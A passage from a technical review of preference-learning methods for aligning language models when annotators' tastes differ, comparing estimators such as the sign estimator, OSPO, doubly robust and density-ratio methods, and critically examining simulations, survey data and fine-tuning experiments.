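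For general rewards, the paper assumes only that the deviations for each response are symmetric, which is slightly too weak for this proof. Suppose three equally common types deviate from the average by 2, −2 and 0 on A, and by −2, 0 and 2 on B. Each set is symmetric, but the differences between them are 4, −2 and −2, which are not symmetric. If A's average reward is 0.3 higher than B's, only 43% of people choose A. The proof works if the deviations for all responses are jointly symmetric, which the paper assumes when rewards are weighted sums of features.

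In that linear case, the estimator recovers the direction of the average weight vector but not its length. The direction determines which policies are optimal for average reward as $\beta$ varies, but not which $\beta$ each policy is optimal for.

Pooled maximum likelihood can fail to recover the average weights even when feature differences between responses are distributed symmetrically. In an example from the paper, two equally common types have weights (2, −1) and (0, 1) on two features, so the average is (1, 0). If the feature differences are independent standard normal variables, the pooled estimate converges to a direction about 13 degrees away from the average, so it misorders about 7% of pairs even with unlimited labels.

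The sign estimator does converge to the right direction, but slowly. With *d* features, the paper bounds its angular error by a quantity of order

$$\left(\frac dn\right)^{1/3},$$

apart from logarithms and other factors that depend on the problem. Pooled maximum likelihood approaches its own, wrong limit at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate. Reducing the sampling error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as many labels with the sign estimator and 100 times as many with pooled training. With 4,096 features, the expression above falls to 13 degrees only at about 350,000 labels.

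The cube root comes from comparing the loss of accuracy with the sampling noise when the estimated direction is tilted by a small angle $\theta$. The tilt reverses the predicted order of a share of pairs proportional to $\theta$. Opinion on those pairs is nearly even, so the expected accuracy falls only in proportion to $\theta^2$, while the sampling noise in the count is of order $\sqrt{\theta/n}$. The two directions cannot be distinguished until $\theta^2$ exceeds the noise, at about $\theta=n^{-1/3}$. The logistic loss changes smoothly on all pairs, with noise of order $\theta/\sqrt n$, so the same comparison gives $n^{-1/2}$.

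Counting misordered labels corresponds to maximum score estimation, which the econometrician Charles Manski introduced in 1975, as Kallus (2025) points out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. Manski's method requires the unobserved influences on a choice to have a median of zero, which symmetric tastes guarantee. In 1990 Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved that the maximum score estimator converges at the cube-root rate to a non-normal distribution. A sharper analysis of it therefore cannot improve the exponent, and the usual confidence intervals do not apply.

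Because the count is hard to minimise directly, the implementation replaces the sign of a score difference *s* with the smooth function $2\sigma(\lambda s)-1$ and raises $\lambda$ during training. At $\lambda=10$, a pair with a score difference of 1 has 0.02% of the gradient weight of a tied pair, so nearly tied pairs dominate the gradient late in training. A convex substitute such as the logistic loss would be easier to minimise but would bring back the pooled estimator's bias. Joel Horowitz showed in 1992 that a smoothed maximum score estimator can converge at nearly the $n^{-1/2}$ rate if the data are regular enough. The cube-root theorem in *The Sign Estimator* covers only the unsmoothed count.

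### An unknown link between rewards and choices

Kallus keeps a single reward function but drops the assumption that the logistic function links reward differences to choice probabilities. In its place is an unknown increasing function $\Phi$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\big(r(A)-r(B)\big).$$

The data then do not determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and stretching $\Phi$ to match changes no probability. The target is therefore the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, because that policy is the same at any scale. Identifying it generally takes at least three responses, since with only two, any positive reward difference fits the data equally well.

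This model allows for disagreement if people's deviations from the average reward difference have the same distribution on every pair, because pooling them then only changes the shape of $\Phi$. But if people agree about grammar and disagree about politics, the same average difference produces different choice shares on the two subjects, and no single link function fits both. The sign estimator tolerates this variation as long as the deviations are symmetric.

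Kallus obtains faster rates under the stronger assumption. The OSPO method estimates the link for each candidate policy by regressing the labels on *h*, then uses that estimate in the likelihood. Errors in this estimate have only a second-order effect on the policy. For simple policy classes and smooth links, the policy error falls like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, nearly as fast as if the link were known. A related method, PSPO, finds the most likely increasing link for each policy. Kallus proves that PSPO is consistent but gives no rate for it.

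A third method, RSPO, compares pairs with other pairs, so it doesn't need to estimate the link. It looks for a policy whose *h* is higher on pairs where people chose the first response than on pairs where they chose the second. For richer policy classes, its guarantee can be much weaker. In one of Kallus's comparisons, its error bound falls like $n^{-1/12}$, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO.

Kallus ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 comparisons each. The true link was an equal mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, as would happen if half the people deviated from the shared reward difference in each direction. DPO got worse as the shift grew. RSPO did too, because its practical version replaces the ranking count with a logistic loss. OSPO did best at every shift.

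### A reward model for each type

If the developer knows each annotator's type, a consistent method can use every label. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' rewards and using the average to relabel the comparisons. Running DPO on the new labels then produces the policy that is optimal for the average reward, without reinforcement learning.

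The new labels must preserve the size of the average reward difference. If that difference is 0.33 in favour of A, the new labels should favour A 58% of the time. Always marking A as the winner would make *h* grow without limit.

Dividing *n* labels on a pair between equally common types need not increase the variance. If all the types are nearly indifferent, the average of their separate estimates has a variance of about 4/*n*, the same as a single estimate from all the labels. Strong preferences raise the variance, to about 16/*n* for three types with reward differences of +3, 0 and −3. If the types are not equally common, the developer can weight each type's reward by its share of the population.

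The method requires training and storing *m* reward models, though the finished system still needs only one policy. With a handful of types, the extra training and storage seem worthwhile to keep the split votes. They are harder to justify when there are many types or some have very few labels, because each network then has little data to generalise from.

### Finding the types with three-way comparisons

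The types are often unknown. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise labels alone are sometimes not enough to separate subpopulations. For example, every pair splits evenly if half the people always rank three responses A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, but also if everyone is indifferent. Asking each person for their favourite of the three separates the two cases, because nobody in the divided population would pick B, while a third of the indifferent people would.

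The mixture method described earlier uses rankings of three or more responses for this reason. Its training algorithm, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and fitting a policy for each type with those probabilities as weights. Shirali and colleagues caution that EM adds considerable complexity and lacks guarantees. The method combines the policies to limit the worst regret of any type rather than to maximise average reward.

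Some apparent disagreement may not come from people belonging to different types. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when data can distinguish lasting differences between people from weak or absent preferences that a forced choice conceals. Adding more types to explain disagreement that comes from weak or absent preferences would only fit noise.

### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) targets win rate against the reference policy. Two simple methods can estimate this from existing comparisons. The first trains a model $\hat g$ of people's preferences and uses it to predict how often the new policy's responses would win, but it fails if the preference model is wrong. The second reweights the observed labels by how likely the new policy is to give each response relative to the reference policy, so it fails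 if the reference policy is estimated wrongly.

The doubly robust estimator combines them. For a pair $(Y_1,Y_2)$ with label *Z*, equal to 1 if the person chose $Y_1$, it averages

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^2\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y_a)\big]+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(Y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_1)}-\frac{\pi(Y_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_2)}\right)\big[Z-\hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\big].$$

The final bracket is the preference model's error on the observed label. If the model is right, that error averages to zero, so wrong weights add no bias. The correction removes the model's bias when the weights are right.

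Suppose the reference policy answers A and B equally often, 70% of people prefer A, and the new policy always answers A. The new policy's true win rate is 60%, counting ties as half. If the preference model estimates that only 60% of people prefer A, the estimated win rate is 55%. With the correct reference probabilities, the correction adds the missing 5 points. If the developer's model of the reference policy instead assigns A a probability of 80%, the correction adds only 3.1 points, giving an estimate of 58.1%. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two models' errors.

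The same product of errors appears in the guarantee for the trained policy. With a weak enough KL penalty, the shortfall in win rate is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$ plus this product. If each error shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, the product still shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. When everyone shares one reward and the Bradley-Terry model holds, Xu and colleagues prove a similar bound for average reward. Their bounds for two-stage training and DPO instead contain a single error on its own, from the reward model and the reference policy respectively.

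Double robustness does not correct for differing tastes, because even a perfect preference model describes only people's pooled choices. In the population where A wins 62% of comparisons but B's average reward is 0.4 higher, the method converges to always answering A as the KL penalty approaches zero.

The weights can also become large enough to destabilise training when responses are long. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the weight for the whole response is about 131. Xu and colleagues cap such weights, but a capped weight can no longer fully correct a wrong preference model. In a test with film reviews, where they knew the true win rate, the uncapped estimator's error was much lower when either model was right. When both were wrong, the error hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons.

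### Density ratios

*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO; Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) uses no preference model. It takes a set of preferred responses and a set of rejected responses, which need not come in pairs. DDRO is consistent for the distribution of preferred responses, $p^+$. The main assumption is that the reference policy is a fixed mixture of the preferred and rejected distributions, $\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-$, with the same *t* for every prompt.

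With $t=\tfrac12$, the logistic version of the loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\,\mathbb E_{p^+}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]-\mathbb E_{p^-}\left[\log\left(2-\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right].$$

The first term makes preferred responses more likely. The second fits the rejected responses with the remaining probability in the mixture, and its minimum is at $\pi=p^+$.

Consistency for $p^+$ is a weaker achievement than it may sound. Suppose the data are pairs of independent draws from the reference policy. Each response then appears among the winners with probability

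$$p^+(y)=2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,B(y),$$

where *B(y)* is its Borda count, counting ties as half. The constant-share assumption holds exactly, but training can at most double a response's probability. If the reference policy gives an excellent answer 10% of the time and everyone prefers it to all the others, DDRO converges to giving it 19% of the time. When tastes differ, the Borda count also carries over its bias against strong minority preferences.

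The error bound is little help in choosing a sample size because its constant is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest probability of any preferred response. For a 50-token response in which each token has a probability of 10%, that factor is at least $10^{100}$. The loss also makes the gradient spike suddenly, so Higuchi and Suzuki wrap each term in a log-sigmoid function. This version roughly matched or beat DPO on five benchmarks with models of up to 7 billion parameters. But *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) points out that the consistency theorem does not cover this version, so the benchmark results are evidence for a loss without that guarantee.

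Takahashi and colleagues instead estimate $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This ratio cannot exceed $1/t$, so their method, RDRO, avoids both the spikes and the enormous constant. It has the same target and needs the same constant-share assumption. When the policy class contains $p^+$, the squared error of both methods is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the typical error is at most of order $n^{-1/4}$.

### How the methods compare

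The rates in the table omit logarithmic factors and assume that the model classes contain the target. The rate for per-type rewards also assumes a fixed number of parameters.

| Method | Data | Main assumption | Consistent for | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement-only loss | One vote per type on each pair | Bradley-Terry within equally common types | Policy optimal for average reward | $n^{-1/2}$ |
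| Corrected DPO | Two comparisons per person | Bradley-Terry within types | An approximation to that policy, best when types are symmetric | None proved |
| Sign estimator | Anonymous pairs | Jointly symmetric tastes | Order by average reward | $n^{-1/3}$ for linear rewards |
| OSPO | Anonymous pairs | One reward and one unknown link | Best policy within a KL limit | $n^{-1/2}$ for simple classes |
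| Per-type rewards and relabelling | Pairs with annotators' types | Bradley-Terry within types | Policy optimal for average reward | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Mixture fitted by EM | Rankings of three or more | Identifiable hidden types | Types' rewards and shares, if EM finds the best fit | None proved |
| Doubly robust | Anonymous pairs | Preference model or reference policy is right | Highest win rate against the reference policy | $n^{-1/2}$ plus the product of the two errors |
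| DDRO, without stabilisation | Unpaired good and bad responses | Constant share preferred | Distribution of preferred responses | $n^{-1/4}$, with a huge constant |
| RDRO | Unpaired good and bad responses | Constant share preferred | Distribution of preferred responses | $n^{-1/4}$ |

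## Simulations and survey data with known or estimated preferences

Simulations can show which of two estimators is closer to the target with, say, 10,000 labels. Rates of convergence rarely show this because they leave out constants. In a simulation, the researcher chooses a reward function for each user type, calculates the average reward, generates labels and measures how far each estimate is from that average. Anonymous labels from real people do not allow this comparison, because they do not determine the average reward. But the researcher also invents the differences between simulated users, so a good result does not show that real people differ in that way. Surveys record real disagreement, but turning answers into rewards requires a model, so the target is itself an estimate.

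### Forty responses on a circle

Shirali and colleagues compared their methods in a small simulation where prompts and responses are both numbers from 1 to 40, arranged on a circle. Three user types are equally common. One type's favourite response is the same number as the prompt, and the other two types' favourites are ten places before and ten places after it. Each type's reward falls linearly to zero with distance from its favourite. The average reward is highest near the two outer favourites, so with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy chooses responses there most often.

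DPO instead learned to answer near the middle favourite, roughly as the Borda count predicts. Corrected DPO with $\alpha=1$, the strength the theory implies, favoured the two outer regions, and larger values of $\alpha$ moved the policy closer to the optimum. The agreement-only loss largely recovered the optimal policy. Shirali and colleagues attribute the small remaining deviations to limited data and imperfect optimisation.

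A developer with real labels could not see this benefit of a larger $\alpha$, because held-out comparisons favour the pooled estimate.

The experiment hardly tests how the losses perform when data is scarce. Forty responses form 780 pairs for each prompt, or 31,200 pairs in all, and Shirali and colleagues generated what they call a large dataset, so the agreement-only loss could discard every split vote and still have plenty of data. They report no results for smaller datasets. The simulation therefore confirms what each loss converges to but does not show how many labels the agreement-only loss needs before it outperforms DPO.

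### Party differences in survey answers

Shirali and colleagues used 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to test whether the Borda count depends on sampling in practice. They treated Republicans, Democrats and people who lean to neither party as three user types. Respondents picked one option from a list rather than comparing pairs, so they assumed that the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If 40% of a group pick one option and 20% pick another, the estimated reward gap is log 2, or about 0.69. These rewards determine the average reward and the Borda count for any distribution of alternatives.

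Among 1,519 questions, a different sampling distribution could change the Borda order in 306 (20%) and the top choice in 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options, starting from equal shares, was enough to change the order. Shirali and colleagues call this a modest change, but with four options at 25% each, it could mean cutting one to 2%. They also searched for the most effective change for each question, so an arbitrary shift of the same size would alter fewer orders. However, a language model's own responses are unlikely to be close to equally common.

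For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the Borda count ranks "not too likely" first, although it is the second or third choice of each political group. Ranking by average reward puts "not at all likely" first, which is the top choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no party leaning. Moving 20% of the sampling probability changes the Borda winner.

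Shirali and colleagues note that the two rankings agree on most questions, possibly because the groups often gave very similar answers. The other four conflicts they illustrate all concern Joe Biden or Kamala Harris, on whom one would expect the parties to disagree strongly. In survey data like these, the pooled estimator's bias would therefore be small on most questions and large on a minority of politically charged ones.

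A party split into two equally large, firmly opposed camps gets the same estimated rewards as a party whose members are all indifferent, so the analysis may miss a good deal of disagreement. The logarithm also makes the average sensitive to rare answers. If the share of a group picking an option falls from 1% to 0.1%, the option's estimated reward falls by 2.3, more than three times the gap between an option that 40% pick and one that 20% pick. The calculation also uses the estimated rewards directly, without sampling any comparisons from them, so it measures bias but not variance.

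### Digital twins

*The Sign Estimator* tests its method on 200 simulated people, drawn from a set of about 2,500 "digital twins". Each twin summarises one real American's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated from each summary the probability that the person would prefer one chatbot response to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a reward function to each persona's probabilities, using 2,880 features from the language model gpt-oss-20b. The experiment treats these fitted rewards as the personas' true rewards, so their average is known exactly.

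From simulated labels, the pooled estimator learned weights 63 degrees away from the true average weights, while the sign estimator's were about 41 degrees away. The pooled estimator ordered about 12% of the 43,834 pairs differently from the true average reward, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. To test the effect of stronger disagreement, the researchers multiplied the variance of the personas' tastes.

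| Variance of tastes | Angle, pooled | Angle, sign | Disagreement, pooled | Disagreement, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

Ranking errors are less frequent than the angles suggest. If the features varied equally in all directions, an error of 63 degrees would put 35% of pairs in the wrong order. The actual figure is 12%, so most of the error must lie in directions along which the responses hardly differ.

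The paper's numbers are not entirely consistent. The table implies a 29% reduction in disagreement, while the main text reports a 40% reduction, from roughly 13% to under 8%. The sample size is even less clear. In the set-up, 4,000 simulated users each label five pairs, which makes 20,000 labels, but the headline result is for 200,000. With 2,880 weights to estimate, that is either 7 or 69 labels per weight. The paper plots the errors against sample size, but its text gives figures only for 200,000 labels and does not discuss whether the pooled estimator does better when labels are few.

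The table also gives some reason to doubt that inconsistency explains the whole gap. If everyone had the same tastes, both estimators would be consistent, and any advantage for the sign estimator would need another explanation. None of the four settings tests this, but the trend suggests that some advantage would remain. Multiplying the variance by 12 widens the gap in angle only from 22 to 25 degrees. The gap in disagreement doubles, from 3.4 to 7.0 points, but a straight line through the four gaps would still leave nearly 3 points if tastes were identical. Optimisation could explain some of this, since after tuning, the researchers trained the sign estimator with a learning rate of 0.01 and the pooled estimator with 0.0001. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the sign estimator can work in practice than that it works because it is consistent.

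The personas do not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, which makes the result more encouraging. They are also fairly alike. The probabilities that two random personas prefer a given response differ by 10 percentage points on average. It is hard to say whether real people are this similar. According to the paper, language models given part of a person's answers could predict that person's other answers with about 88% accuracy, but those were answers to survey questions, not choices between chatbot responses. The linear rewards also match GPT-4o-mini's probabilities only loosely. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.08, as large as that between a 50% chance and an 86% chance.

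### Dividing the simulated users into segments

*The Sign Estimator* also compares both estimators with a method that uses the annotators' identities. This method, a version of EM, assigns each user to exactly one of *K* segments, then averages the segments' weights. With *K* = 1, it is the pooled estimator.

Two segments did better than one, but three and five did worse than two, and none matched the sign estimator. More segments can describe the population more accurately, so the decline beyond two may be due to higher variance. The paper suggests this explanation, but also that the algorithm may have converged to a poor solution.

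High variance would be unsurprising with 20,000 labels, because each of the five segments would have about 4,000 labels for 2,880 weights. It is a less convincing explanation with 200,000 labels, or about 40,000 per segment.

Assignment errors could be as harmful. Suppose there are two segments, and on each pair, members of one prefer A with probability 55% and members of the other with probability 45%. Five labels then identify a user's segment correctly only 59% of the time. The algorithm also fits each segment to the same labels it used to assign the users, so chance agreement can look like shared taste. Collecting more labels from each person would reduce this problem, but recruiting more people who each give five labels would not.

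### Varying the number of labels

Few simulations measure how the error changes as labels are added. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, a 2026 paper, does so for a single shared reward fitted to distorted features. As in Pukdee and colleagues' simulation, more comparisons reduced only the sampling error.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, varied the number of labels from people with different tastes. They make the average reward identifiable by recording how long each choice takes, assuming that people decide faster when they care more. In their model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches an upper or lower boundary, and the boundary reached determines the choice. The evidence drifts at a speed *V*, the difference in the person's reward between the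 two options. The model reduces to Bradley-Terry if response times are ignored. When they are used, a suitably weighted average of the choices is consistent for the average of *V*, even if each person answers only once.

In the simplest simulation, *V* is spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, with an average of 0.25. As the number of labels rose from 1,000 to 1 million, the pooled estimator's error levelled off, while the response-time estimator's error kept falling. Echenique and colleagues say their estimator dominates the pooled one, but the model's formulas suggest that it doesn't when there are few labels. The typical errors below come from a calculation that is not in the paper and assumes that the boundary is known.

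| Labels | Pooled | Response-time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| 2,000 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

The pooled estimator converges to 0.223 instead of 0.25, but the response-time estimator has about 3.2 times its variance. The crossover formula predicts that the response-time estimator becomes more accurate at about 2,000 labels. In a second simulation, people's tastes vary less, which cuts the pooled estimator's bias to about 0.01 and moves the crossover to roughly 14,500 labels. Estimating the boundary adds error to the response-time method, so the true crossovers are probably somewhat later. In both simulations the pooled estimator gets the sign right in the limit, so someone who only wants to know which response is better loses nothing by using it.

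Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and $10 later. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person and used the average fitted weights as the target. They then drew samples of 100 to 5,000 choices and hid who had made each one. The response-time estimate was closer to the target direction at nearly every sample size. With 5,000 choices, it was about 3.6 degrees away, while the pooled estimate had levelled off at about 6.5 degrees.

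This is some of the most direct evidence on real disagreement, since the preferences come from real people. It suggests that a consistent method can do better even with modest samples, at least when there are only two features. But both errors are small, and results from choices about money may not carry over to choices between long texts, where response time also depends on reading speed. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. If people differ in how cautious they are, the boundary estimate converges to that of the least cautious person.

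### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions can also reveal how strong a preference is. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many repeats it takes to rank language models by average reward. If a person prefers A with probability *p* on a given task, the log-odds can be written as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

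Since $p^k$ is the probability that A wins *k* comparisons in a row, *k* repeats are enough to estimate the *k*th term without bias. Stopping after *d* terms leaves a bias that shrinks exponentially with *d*. The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average reward between two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this growth rate. Averaging maximum likelihood estimates restricted to the permitted range is simpler, but can need a number of repeats proportional to $1/\Delta^2$.

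In the most divided simulated population, A is better than B by 1 in 34% of cases and worse by 0.49 in the rest, so A is better by 0.015 on average. But A wins only 49.9% of comparisons, so a pooled ranking puts B first. A second comparison does not help this estimator, because the term it adds, $p^2-(1-p)^2$, equals the first term, $p-(1-p)$, and so only rescales it. The expected estimate still ranks B higher with three comparisons, but ranks A higher with four.

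However, Aiyer and Shao report the number of repeats at which the expected ranking becomes correct, not the error for a fixed number of labels. They note that this does not determine how many people and tasks are needed. With four repeats, the expected estimate in this example is only about 0.001 instead of 0.015, and distinguishing it from zero would take more than a million cases, each with four comparisons. Even if the reward gap in every case were observed exactly, ranking A first with 95% probability would take about 6,000 cases. The pooled estimator's mistake reduces the reward by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

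Aiyer and Shao ran a second simulation with rewards estimated from votes on LM Arena, a website where users compare language models. They grouped the prompts into 30 clusters and ranked five models whose average rewards were 0.005 apart. When they reweighted the clusters to make the simpler method's bias as harmful as possible, that method needed many more repeats, while the other methods were hardly affected.

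Repeats may be hard to obtain from existing data. An early LM Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per person, and not necessarily on the same question. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods randomises how many repeats it uses. In the simulations that varied $\Delta$, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per case, though some cases needed more. A developer with a fixed budget would still have to decide whether to use the next label for a repeat or a new person, and Aiyer and Shao's experiments do not test that choice.

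## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

Fine-tuning a language model introduces errors that most simulations leave out. The network may be unable to represent the best policy, and training may not find the best one it can represent. Shirali and colleagues tested whether a consistent loss still gets closer to average reward under these conditions.

### Three simulated user types

Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The prompts and response pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot conversations. The average reward cannot be determined from the dataset's human labels, so the researchers replaced them with labels from three equally common simulated user types, who prefer long, short and medium-length text. After they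 removed the longest texts, 160,800 pairs remained for training and 17,104 for testing. Each reward depends only on text length, so it is known which response in each test pair has the higher average reward.

Shirali and colleagues trained ordinary DPO on pairs that were each labelled by one randomly chosen type, and the agreement-only loss on pairs that all three types labelled the same way. They also trained reward models on both kinds of label. The table shows the share of test pairs that each model ordered correctly by average reward. Each figure is a mean over five random seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

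| Training | Pooled labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67.4% (65.6–68.8) | 71.7% (66.6–75.2) |
| Reward model | 89.6% (85.4–92.3) | 93.9% (92.0–95.3) |

Unanimous labels helped with every seed. When runs are matched by seed, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is 0.3 to 8.3 points for direct training and 1.8 to 6.8 points for reward models, so the gain is fairly clearly positive but its size is uncertain.

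### The uncounted votes

The agreement-only loss had an advantage here that it would not have in practice. With one vote per type on each pair, it would have to discard every pair with a split vote. Shirali and colleagues instead kept drawing new votes from all three types until all three agreed, so the loss kept all 160,800 pairs. The comparison does not account for the extra votes.

That cost could be large. Suppose the types that like long and short text have reward differences of *d* and −*d* on a pair, and the third type has a difference of *c*. The probability of a unanimous vote is

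$$\sigma(d)\sigma(-d)\sigma(c)+\sigma(-d)\sigma(d)\sigma(-c)=\sigma(d)\sigma(-d)\le\tfrac14.$$

Agreement then takes at least four rounds, or 12 votes, on average. At 12 votes per pair, the agreement-only loss would use about 1.9 million votes, while DPO used 160,800. With DPO's budget, the agreement-only loss would have only about 13,400 unanimous labels. The experiment does not show which method would do better with equal budgets, so it does not test sample efficiency.

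A unanimous label is also less noisy. If the average reward difference is 0.5, a unanimous vote of three types favours the better response 82% of the time, while one person with that reward difference would choose it 62% of the time. Unanimous labels might therefore help even if everyone had the same preferences and there were no bias to remove. Still, 160,800 noisy labels should be plenty for learning a reward that depends only on length, so lower bias probably explains most of the gain, at least for the reward models.

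The choice between a reward model and a direct method made a much bigger difference. A reward model trained on pooled labels was 18 points more accurate than the consistent direct loss. However, the set-up disadvantaged direct training. Shirali and colleagues used a uniform reference policy, which makes the induced reward proportional to the response's log-probability, apart from a constant. Every extra token lowers that log-probability, so it is hard for the policy to give longer text a higher reward. The experiment also measures only how well each model ranks existing responses, and omits the final step of training a policy against the reward model.

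The test omits two obvious competing methods. Corrected DPO would need only two comparisons from each person, and separate reward models for each type could use every vote.

### Losses designed for limited networks

Other experiments assume one shared preference and try to reduce the errors that come from a limited network. Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. They compared it with DPO and two variants: IPO, which uses a squared loss, and DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep the preferred response likely. They evaluated the methods on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 exam-style questions with ten options each, and on RewardBench 2, a set of about 1,870 prompts for testing reward models. For MMLU-Pro, the correct answer was the preferred response and a wrong answer was the rejected one. In some runs they trained on data from the same source as the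 test data, and in others on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset.

AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test set and training source. The results for Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to MMLU-Pro are the easiest to interpret.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

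AuxDPO was not always the best method. IPO did slightly better with Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. The main results also have no measure of spread, as Gopalan and colleagues give error bars over 20 seeds only in charts of runs that varied the number of trainable parameters. In those runs, AuxDPO had a clearer advantage when very few parameters were trainable, as one would expect if it corrects for a limited policy.

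The experiments include no two-stage baseline, so they do not show whether AuxDPO achieves its purpose of getting closer to the two-stage policy. The version for large models adds a small bonus for large auxiliary variables to stop them from shrinking to zero. The theorem behind AuxDPO does not include this bonus.

Mohri and Zhong tested SA-DPO, their version of DPO with a margin that shrinks for similar responses. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller preference dataset. They compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a direct method that has a fixed margin and no reference policy. They split the test pairs into two groups at the median difference in meaning between the two responses. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly, with standard deviations over five seeds.

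| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, distinct | 76.6 ± 0.5% | 78.0 ± 0.3% | 79.0 ± 0.4% |
| Llama, similar | 71.6 ± 0.5% | 72.2 ± 0.3% | 73.4 ± 0.4% |
| Llama, most similar fifth | 59.0 ± 1.5% | 65.0 ± 1.3% | 70.0 ± 0.3% |
| Qwen, distinct | 77.4 ± 0.2% | 78.7 ± 0.5% | 79.8 ± 0.6% |
| Qwen, similar | 72.7 ± 0.5% | 73.3 ± 0.4% | 74.6 ± 0.6% |

The gains over DPO are mostly about two points, but they reach 11 points on the hardest pairs. Mohri and Zhong also compared responses that the Qwen models wrote to conversational prompts. PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, preferred SA-DPO's response to DPO's 58.5% of the time. Mohri and Zhong give no spread for this figure, and with fewer than about 130 prompts, its 95% confidence interval would include 50%.

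Another of Mohri and Zhong's experiments casts doubt on their explanation for these accuracy gains, though the gains themselves may be real. They argue that SA-DPO does better because it does not force near-synonymous responses apart. But when they trained both methods on 100 artificial pairs of near-synonyms, SA-DPO separated the responses more than DPO did, with a final score difference of about 6.3 compared with 1.7.

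### Direct and two-stage training

Early experiments disagreed about whether direct or two-stage training produces better language models. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO outperformed PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute this result to a weak reward model, trained from GPT-2-large for only three epochs. They also summarise two 2024 studies that favoured PPO. Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that PPO consistently outperformed DPO on benchmarks once they used large batches, normalised the advantage estimates and gradually updated the reference policy. They also found that DPO may favour responses unlike those in its training data, and suggested that repeating DPO with new data might work better. Hamish Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could outperform DPO when the reward model was good.

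In experiments with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, Noam Razin and colleagues found in 2025 that DPO's induced reward was less accurate than a trained reward model. Gokul Swamy and colleagues found that collecting data online did little to improve DPO with Pythia-1.4B. Shi and colleagues summarise both results.

Shi and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment with GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They used the scores from an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They used 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, for training and 2,000 for evaluation, and ran the experiment with three random seeds.

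Two-stage training did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was limited. Online DPO also did better when both were limited, but the reward model was then much weaker than the policy. When neither was limited, two-stage training gained an advantage as Shi and colleagues increased the scale of the rewards. These results match the theory, although the models are small and the researchers did little tuning.

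The second stage trained the policy by regression instead of PPO, fitting differences in the policy's induced reward to the reward model's differences on newly generated pairs of responses. Both methods therefore learned from new responses, which makes the comparison fairer but less informative about PPO's compute requirements and instability.

### Varying the number of labels

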